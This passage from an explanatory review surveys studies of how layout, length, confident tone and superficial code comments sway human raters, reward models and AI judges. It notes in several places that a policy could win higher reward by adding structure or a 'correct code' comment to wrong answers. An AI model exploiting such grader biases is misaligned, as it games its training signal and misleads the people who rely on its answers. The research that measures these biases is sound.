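The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. The result encodes how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair. Because it uses so few at a time, each feature tends to represent one recognisable contrast, such as lists versus paragraphs.

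In the second stage, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast between the answers. To check the description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs and decides which answer in each pair it fits better. The researchers drop the feature if those decisions don't correlate with the feature's actual values.

Only at the third stage do people's choices come in. For each feature, the researchers fit

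P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their word counts. The number α allows for any general tendency to choose A, β gives the strength of the feature's link with preference, and γ takes care of length. A positive β for headings thus means that people tended to choose the answer with more headings even when the two were equally long. This is a useful safeguard, given how often formatting and length go together.

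The first two stages don't use the labels, and they show what a dataset can measure. Labellers can only reward formatting differences that are present in the answers. If both answers in every pair had numbered steps, for example, people's choices couldn't show whether they preferred numbered steps.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found two features that predicted preference across them: giving a direct, relevant answer, and using structured formatting instead of paragraphs. The table shows some of the results on structure, as percentage-point changes in the predicted chance of winning with length held constant. LMArena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers. Annotators for Community Alignment chose among four answers in conversations they had started themselves. HH-RLHF contains people's rankings of model-written answers.

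| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of abstract advice on mindset | +17 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

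If two answers on LMArena are otherwise evenly matched, a 19-point difference means the formatted one wins about 60% of the time. That is a reward gap of about 0.38, compared with 0.24 in the invented Git example. Training with the same KL coefficient of 0.1 would turn even odds between the two answers into nearly 50 to 1 in favour of the formatted one. The gap in Community Alignment is larger, at 74% to 26%.

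The Reddit result shows that people don't always prefer steps. Voters there also liked slang and unhedged answers, and jokes did slightly better than advice. Developers who mix several datasets may be combining opposite preferences about tone, though preferences about structured layout are more consistent across datasets than most.

Movva and colleagues estimated a separate β for each annotator in Community Alignment and found that people disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature. The estimates averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42. A positive value means the annotator prefers paragraphs, and the researchers report that 18% do. This preference also varied with age, education and gender. A single reward model trained on everyone's labels would learn the majority's preference and favour lists even for people who prefer paragraphs.

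Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, from these results because correctness might decide those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their figures therefore come from questions about travel, personal advice, politics and similar topics. They show that people like structured answers when there is little to get wrong, but not whether that preference holds when one answer would cause harm, such as deleting the user's files.

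Labellers' liking for lists could carry over to technical questions even if they never intended it to. One annotator explained that a list made a bicycle route easier to follow, which is a sensible reason to use one there but doesn't justify splitting a one-line command into five steps. A similar risk arises with environmental sustainability in Community Alignment, where answers that mentioned it lost by 34 points. Most of the annotators were in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject seems unlikely to explain the result. The answers had brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it, for example in reply to a request for help with building a website. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

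### Better prediction, worse answers

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used a second automated method in *Dataset Featurization*. They took 1,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from SHP. A language model compared each answer with five others and proposed features that set it apart. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers kept up to 50 features for each dataset, choosing those that most helped another model to reproduce the original texts. GPT-4 then scored answers from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a simple statistical model learned to predict people's choices from these scores.

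With all 50 features, the model predicted 68.1% of choices in HH-RLHF and 67.9% in SHP, where guessing would get 50%. Fourteen features written by experts did about as well, at 68.9% and 65.9%. Much of what decides a choice is therefore missing from these lists, and some of it is presumably chance.

The researchers also used each model to choose the best of several answers, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its choice with a random alternative. For SHP the two measures moved apart:

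| Features used (SHP) | Choices predicted correctly | Chosen answer beats a random one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 | 67.9% | 55% |

Increasing the number of features from 14 to 50 made the model better at predicting votes but much worse at picking answers. Bravansky and colleagues also found that the five-feature version was the most consistent when trained on different halves of the data, and they suspect that the larger versions pick up noise and accidental correlations. If so, some of what predicts forum votes doesn't help find good answers. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 Turbo may be biased and the decline was small on HH-RLHF, where the win rate fell from 82% to 80%.

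### Two explanations for one record

The 60% win rate for formatted answers on LMArena could arise even if raters ignored formatting. In an invented example, 70% of formatted answers are correct but only 50% of plain ones, because better models also format more. Raters judge only correctness and choose at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. The formatted answer is the only correct one in 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, of pairs. Another 50% of pairs are ties, and the formatted answer wins half of those, which adds 25% and brings its total to 60%.

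Suppose instead that formatted and plain answers are equally often correct, and that raters ignore correctness and pick the formatted one six times in ten. The total is again 60%. Neither controlling for length nor using a larger dataset would separate the two cases. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause the preferences they predict. They add that a model can learn a feature from the data either way, so the consequences for training may be similar. But the difference is large for a developer deciding what to do, because the reward favours appearance alone only in the second case.

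LMArena and HelpSteer3-Preference both compare answers from different models, so raters could seem to prefer headings just because a strong model uses them often. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists was even stronger, and differences in ability between models can't explain it because one model wrote all four candidate answers.

A difference in content might still explain some of the preference for lists. When a model answers the same question four times, it may use bullet points for practical suggestions and paragraphs for reflection. Annotators clearly wanted practical suggestions, since direct, relevant answers gained 36 points in the same dataset. Movva and colleagues estimated each effect separately and controlled only for length, so some of the 48 points that paragraphs lost may be due to vagueness. They also put the ten strongest features of each dataset into one calculation,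 and all ten from Community Alignment remained statistically significant. The preference for lists is therefore probably more than a by-product of a preference for practical advice, but it could be well below 48 points once the two are separated.

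## Experiments on people judging well-presented answers

Votes and labels show which answer people chose, but not whether they noticed that an answer was wrong. Several research groups have tested this more directly by finding or planting errors in answers and then asking people to judge those answers.

### Programmers and an early ChatGPT

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with those the askers had accepted. Two of the researchers checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence against documentation, tutorials and the accepted answers. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. These error rates are now out of date. The researchers also tried GPT-4 on 21 questions that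 GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly.

Answers to how-to questions were especially wordy. The researchers found padding in 87% of them, compared with 60% of answers to debugging questions. They attribute this to ChatGPT's tendency to write how-to answers as step-by-step descriptions. The how-to answers were wrong about as often as the rest (53%).

Many of the errors were hard to see. Only 2% of the faults in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, which a computer would reject at once. Nearly half were logic errors, and 39% were misuses of functions or libraries, some of which didn't exist. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT's wording was more confident, while human answers more often warned of side effects.

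Twelve programmers, eleven of them students and one a software engineer, then judged ChatGPT's answers against human ones. They saw the two answers to each question unlabelled and in random order. The researchers had drawn eight questions at random, and ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly. Each participant covered about five questions in 20 minutes, which gave 56 pairs of ratings.

The participants preferred the human answers 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. They rated the human answers as more correct (4.4 out of 5, against 3.2 for ChatGPT), more concise and more useful. But they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. With so few participants, the 35% and 39% figures could each easily be off by ten percentage points.

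Of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred, 77% were wrong. However, five of the eight ChatGPT answers on offer (63%) were wrong, and participants preferred ChatGPT only about 20 times, so they chose roughly three more wrong answers than they would be expected to if they had ignored correctness. Still, nothing here suggests that correctness guided these choices.

In interviews afterwards, ten of the twelve said that correctness was the main thing they had looked for. Of the six who mentioned language style, four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language and two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Asked why they had missed errors, seven cited logical, insightful explanations and comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions, which is roughly what apparent thoroughness means. Six blamed their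 own lack of expertise.

Five participants also mentioned format and visual appearance, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Kabir and colleagues gave both answers the same fonts and code style to make them hard to tell apart, but participants still identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time. One cited its sequence of header, body and summary as a clue. Some may have preferred the human answer because they distrusted ChatGPT, in which case the 35% figure understates how persuasive its presentation was.

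### Errors planted on purpose

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers with specified flaws. They collected twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, leaving out mathematics and coding because those need expertise to judge. Some answers were correct. Others had one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and others were correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind was written at about 100 words and at about 50. The researchers checked every answer and edited those that didn't fit the intended kind. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

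On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons between pairs of versions. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200, and GPT-4 also served as a judge. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred.

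| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowd workers' ratings imply that a 100-word answer with several major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time. The experts' ratings imply that the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. The crowd workers' figure is close to the 56% in the invented Git example, which also compared a long wrong answer with a short correct one.

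The crowd workers' choices agreed with the experts' barely more often than chance would produce. Random clicking should weaken all of their preferences by about the same proportion, but their preference for length weakened much less than their preference for answers without major errors. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered scores by 93 points among crowd workers and 154 among experts, so the crowd showed about 60% of the experts' preference for length. Major errors lowered scores by about 50 points among crowd workers and 234 among experts, so the crowd showed little more than a fifth of the experts' preference for avoiding them.

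The experts also favoured longer answers. They rated a short correct answer about the same as a long one with around three minor errors, mostly invented names and wrong numbers. In a technical answer, one wrong name or number can make a command fail. GPT-4 penalised poor language more than factual errors, and rated correct answers in bad English below fluent ones with major errors.

Wu and Aji also asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made little difference to the crowd workers' judgements: they rated short answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct ones at 963.

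### Confident tone and longer explanations

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to write either with authority, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Paid crowd workers then marked each answer for several kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

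| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors, but crowd workers reported the fewest in them. Crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the instruction changed more than the tone. Comparing the crowd's reports with the researchers' counts allows for some of these differences, although the researchers knew what they were testing.

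Long words and technical terms had no such effect. Crowd workers reported similar numbers of factual errors in answers written in complex and simple language. Some signs of expertise therefore seem to make raters less watchful while others don't, so numbered steps may not affect raters the way an assertive tone does.

Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. A bad impression of the answer had affected a judgement that should have been separate. A good impression from a tidy layout could plausibly make an answer seem more accurate.

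When a separate group rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the score far less than refusals did. Raters can see a refusal immediately but have to work to find a factual error.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of a model's responses while keeping its answer to each question the same. In their main test of length, 179 people read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (64 to 115 words on average, depending on the model) and some with a short one (24 to 34 words). Others were a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

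Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. Longer explanations raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, and people didn't get better at telling the two apart. The researchers measured this ability by the chance that a person would give a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

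These readers had little chance of checking the model's answers. Most lacked the relevant knowledge, and those who saw trivia questions were told not to look up the answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, readers also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

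### Preferences between programs that work

Experts don't agree on what good presentation is either. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem in different styles. In 765 pairs, one program has few comments and the other has many. The rest differ in efficiency, readability or how far they split the work into separate functions. For each pair, three experts from a group of 73 said which program they would choose in their daily work, using a six-point scale with no neutral option.

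The experts disagreed more about comments than about any other feature. Two experts rating the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points on comments, compared with 1.49 on readability. The gap for comments was almost exactly the 1.94 points expected if each expert had picked one of the six points on the scale at random. Firm but opposite tastes would produce the same gap, so the experts were not necessarily careless.

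This seems to conflict with the experiment by Figl and colleagues, in which commented code got clearly higher ratings. But Figl's participants rated how helpful an answer was, while Mokhova's experts chose code to work with. People can also disagree a lot even when they prefer one option on average. The quality of the comments may matter too. Mokhova and colleagues had a language model write the heavily commented versions, and in the example they print, many of the comments only restate the line below. The function in that example crashes if the input is 0, which none of the comments mentions.

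Given this result, the close agreement among HelpSteer3-Preference's labellers seems to come more from their instructions and the dataset's filtering than from a taste that programmers share.

Mokhova and colleagues also gave the choices to 13 language models, first as descriptions ("minimal commenting" or "extensive commenting") and then as the programs themselves. For GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, the two choices matched only 25% of the time, so it usually picked the program in the style it had rejected. Some smaller models seemed consistent only because they always chose the option in the same position. When the researchers asked for ratings on the experts' scale, GPT-5 mini's ratings were spread similarly to the experts' overall but often differed from them on individual pairs. Its reasons could be superficial. In one case it strongly preferred a program that tries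 every possible combination of items to a much faster one, partly because the slow program was simple.

Both programs in a pair were meant to work, so these choices reflect taste and can't show whether comments help people find mistakes.

### When readers catch the error

Expertise appears to help people spot errors, but its effect is hard to separate from that of time. Wu and Aji's experts judged answers to questions that needed no specialist knowledge, and they spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd workers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The experts may have found more errors because they read more carefully. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, familiarity with a question's topic was not significantly linked to missing errors, though twelve participants are too few to rule out a link.

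Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 hours labelling ChatGPT's 517 answers, about 25 minutes on each. Their participants had about two minutes per answer, including time to fill in the ratings. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.60 to check two answers for errors, a median of over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore took less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two answers, and properly checking one doubtful fact could take most of that time.

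Running the code helps readers catch some errors. All twelve programmers in the ChatGPT study tested code from at least one answer, and most also used an online tool that runs code in the browser. They often missed errors that they could only have found by running a program in a full development environment or reading long documentation. Running code also helps only if the reader knows what should happen, since a command like `git reset --hard` shows no error when it discards uncommitted changes.

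We can use the simple model of a rater who sometimes checks to estimate how these differences could affect training. If raters caught errors 61% of the time, as Kabir's participants did, a wrong answer could win at most 39% of comparisons with a right one, however good it looked. With assertive answers, Hosking's crowd workers reported about 9% as many factual errors as the researchers. At that rate of checking, a wrong answer would win most comparisons once 55% of the raters who hadn't checked preferred its presentation. These figures are rough because the two studies measured error-finding in different ways and on different material.

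None of these studies compared numbered steps with plain paragraphs while keeping the content the same, so their results on tone and length apply to layout only by analogy. They do give some idea of what would make presentation useful, since Kabir's participants asked for links to official documentation and a way to run code inside the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues found that a change of wording could help even people who had no way to check the answers. They kept only the ratings where the model's stated confidence matched the probability it had assigned to its answer, so "I am not sure" appeared with answers the model had given a low probability. In those ratings, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the model's usual explanations.

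## Paired tests of reward models and AI judges

The experiments on people did not compare numbered steps with plain paragraphs that had the same content. Researchers have made that comparison with reward models and AI judges, which can score thousands of answers cheaply. In a paired test, the researcher prepares two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, and compares their scores.

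### Building a pair

A quicker method is to compare the average reward of answers with and without steps in a large set of existing answers. It has the same weakness as votes and labels, because answers with steps may also be longer or correct more often.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead define the effect of a feature as the change in reward when an answer gains the feature and keeps everything else:

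effect = average of [R(answer with the feature) − R(same answer without it)]

Real datasets contain only one of the two versions, so a language model has to write the other, and it usually changes more than the instruction asks. Suppose a researcher asks a model to put a plain, slightly misspelt explanation of `git reset` into numbered steps. The model will probably correct the spelling too. If the reward rises, the increase attributed to the steps will include any effect of the corrected spelling.

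RATE solves this by rewriting twice. A model rewrites the original answer as steps, then turns the stepped version back into plain prose. The researcher compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Both are spelled correctly, so spelling no longer affects the difference between them.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. One of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words, had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixed the typos unasked, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Over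 the whole set, the estimates from the single rewrite and the comparison of averages became more misleading as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero.

The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the change, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the feature. Spelling corrections fit the first assumption well, but formatting changes may not. A model that turns a paragraph into a list might add a step, such as opening a terminal, to fill out the list. If it drops that step when it turns the list back into a paragraph, the two rewrites differ in content as well as layout, and the double rewrite doesn't remove the difference in content.

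Adding steps to plain answers can also have a different effect from removing them from step-by-step answers. Reber and colleagues therefore calculate the two effects separately and advise researchers to consider which one they need. The effect of adding steps is presumably more relevant for a policy that mostly writes plain prose.

For several leading reward models of the time, comparing averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length and complexity than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that some reported length bias may come mainly from the cruder method. The double rewrite is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

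### A liking for structure that people share

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to test five features, with 100 questions for each: structure, length, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. The questions for structure, length and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites.

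Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language research and needed specialist knowledge. They compared the human choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset, and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. This figure, like the others in the table, appears to be the average for the reward models.

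| Feature added to the answer | Reward models choose it | People choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Structure had the highest rate of the three, but also the smallest gap between models and people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of structure pairs (a later passage gives 12.6%), compared with an average of 39.4% across all features and models. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Judged against people's choices, structure is the least serious of the five problems.

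Low disagreement doesn't show that the models favour structure only when it is appropriate. Two graders who each pick the structured version 89.5% of the time, regardless of the question, would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or about 19%, of pairs. The observed 12.6 to 15% is only a little lower, and with 100 pairs the difference could be due to chance. The reward models share people's general preference for structure, but there's little evidence that they prefer unstructured answers in the same cases as people do.

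The majority vote also makes people look more united than they were. Judging by the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report, all three people agreed on only about 42% of the structure pairs. If majorities for and against structure were equally likely to be unanimous, roughly three-quarters of the individual votes went to the structured version.

To find where the models' preference might come from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two answers had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The gap between this figure and the models' 89.5% doesn't show that training enlarged the preference, because a paired test counts only which answer scores higher. A reward model that fitted the annotators' choices exactly would, with everything else equal, give lists an extra reward of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. It would then choose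 the list in every pair where nothing else differed. People also preferred structure more strongly in the test pairs than in the training data, perhaps because the contrast was easier to notice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did find overreliance on the five features taken together, which had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

The structure result calls for caution because the appendix gives the same instruction, word for word, for undoing added structure as for undoing flattery. It asks GPT-4o to remove agreeable language. This may be a copying error in the appendix. If the researchers did use this instruction, the "plain" versions could have kept much of their formatting, and it would be hard to tell what people and models were responding to.

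The test also doesn't cover correctness, because neither version was meant to be wrong. It shows that a reward model would probably score U, the correct five-step Git answer, higher than the same content in plain prose, but not whether it would score T higher than S.

### When the wrong answer looks better

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) fills this gap by varying style and correctness together. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, and each has a correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of both, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger model.

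For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used unit tests or reference solutions to find one right answer and one wrong one. For chat questions, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. The errors can be very small, as in a wrong answer that says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong sentence continued with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its reward rose to 4.66.

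Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Three correct versions and three wrong ones give nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues group into three scores. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style. "Hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50% on each.

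Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, averaged 46.6% on the hard pairs across the four subjects, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Style therefore slightly outweighed correctness in its ratings. Correctness still had some effect, since a model that rated answers by style alone would have scored close to zero.

Newer models do better. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints scores for older reward models and for Skywork-Reward-V2, a later series:

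| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first model in the table is also one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Its preference for structure may match people's, but its hard score shows that some combination of structure and length often makes it choose the wrong answer.

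A model's hard score can be higher because it detects more errors or because style affects it less, and the gap between its easy and hard scores helps to distinguish the two. The gap is 47 points for Skywork's older model and 22 for the newer 8B model. Internlm2's gap is only 17, but its hard score is lower than the newer model's because it misses more errors in general. The smallest V2 model detects more errors than any of the three older models, but style still changes its accuracy by 35 points.

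The best scores in 2026 are higher still. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Since the easy and normal scores can't exceed 100%, its hard score must be at least 78.4%. The AI judge proposed in *Skill-RM*, which follows written evaluation procedures, averaged 91.5% with one underlying model and 84.2% with a larger one.

However, the hard score doesn't isolate formatting. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones. In chat, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and wrong answers with markdown average 489, so the wrong answer may contain much useful information that the correct one lacks. The difference is much smaller for code, at 503 tokens against 658. Comparing detailed plain text with detailed markdown comes closest to testing layout, but the published score averages this comparison with two others in which the amount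 of detail also changes.

Even so, this is a much better test than RewardBench's mathematics questions, where layout and correctness are paired by accident. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that those questions favour reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4.

### Longer answers that lose

If reward models simply favoured longer answers, lengthening a correct answer would help it beat a wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution for each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions with instructions to explain more, detail each step thoroughly and add context, which raised their average length to 477 words.

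They then measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, a model from 2023, behaves as the simple account predicts. It can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% score is very unlikely to reflect any ability to assess the mathematics. A verbose wrong solution would probably have scored just as well.

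The four newer models do the opposite. They score between 7.5 and 25 points lower with the extra explanation, and AllenAI-Llama-8B falls close to chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the developers, who chose training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have over-corrected. A policy trained on such a reward could learn to leave out working that a reader needs.

Some of the drop may be deserved. A small model that stretches a solution to almost three times its length can easily introduce mistakes, which a good reward model should penalize, and the paper doesn't mention rechecking the verbose solutions. But one reward model lost more than three times as many points as another on the same texts, so any such mistakes would have had to affect the models very unevenly.

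It is surprising that these models penalise length, because two of them, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, did better on RM-Bench when the correct answer was the longer, more elaborate one. The most likely explanation is that RM-Bench compares a summary with a full answer, while Fein and colleagues compare a complete solution with a padded version of it. A reward model could favour detail up to a point and penalise it afterwards. The tests also differ in formatting and subject matter, so this explanation is a guess.

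Averages across many questions would have hidden the reversal. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark, reward rises with length for all four newer models, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (DeBERTa's is 0.61). These correlations don't establish that the newer models have a milder form of the old bias, because longer answers may be better on average or belong to questions that attract higher scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

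Besides length, they tested hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average when the hedged answer was the correct one. The models also usually gave a wrong answer a higher reward when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that crowd workers overlooked errors in assertive text. In technical answers, this bias could make a model less likely to say that a command might not suit the user's system.

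All five models also responded to two features that readers would hardly notice. Their accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list of choices, and their rewards correlated, positively or negatively, with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. A language model's formatting habits are part of its style, so a preference for headings could partly be a preference for the writing of a model that tends to use them.

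### Code that only looks different

Code makes cleaner pairs than prose, because a program does the same thing whatever its comments say. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used this to test AI judges that decide whether a program is correct without running it. They took 200 beginner-level competition problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. After removing all comments, they made six superficial changes:

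- a comment suggesting that an expert wrote the code
- a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it
- the comment "correct code"
- comments that describe the wrong task
- variable names replaced by random strings of 24 letters
- an extra function that the program never uses.

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted Python programs as correct.

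| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Wrong task described | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |

About one in eight incorrect programs passed GPT-4o's evaluation only because of two words in a comment. The larger Llama model was more susceptible, accepting 16.5% of incorrect Python programs without the comment and 41.9% with it.

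Most of these changes make a judge more lenient or stricter on correct and incorrect programs alike, so they can be hard to see in overall accuracy. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, adding the comment that the code is correct lowers GPT-4o's accuracy only from 73.9% to 71.6%. It raises Llama's from 66.3% to 70.7%, because Llama had been rejecting too many correct programs. Even where accuracy rises, the effect would be a problem in training, since a policy could raise its reward for bad code just by adding the comment.

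Misdescribing the task had the largest effect on GPT-4o, and it mostly hurt correct programs. The judges seem to have compared the comments with the problem and noticed that they didn't match. By contrast, the invented Git comment describes the task correctly but the code falsely, since it says the user's changes will be kept and the command below it deletes them. Moon and colleagues didn't test comments of this kind, though the result for "correct code" suggests that they could mislead judges quite effectively.

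Random variable names make code harder for people to read, but they usually made the judges more favourable. In a more detailed test with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, single-letter names lowered acceptance, while names of two or more letters raised it, and longer names raised it further.

The unused functions are this study's closest test of apparent thoroughness, because they make a program look more substantial without changing what it does. Adding one had no consistent effect. Adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 79.7% to 89.3% for correct Python programs and from 36.5% to 53.4% for incorrect ones. It also made the programs more than five times as long, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

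Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. Comments describing the wrong task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points, compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The programming language made almost no difference. Asking a judge to write test cases before judging reduced the effects but didn't remove them.

### What a grader's bias means for training

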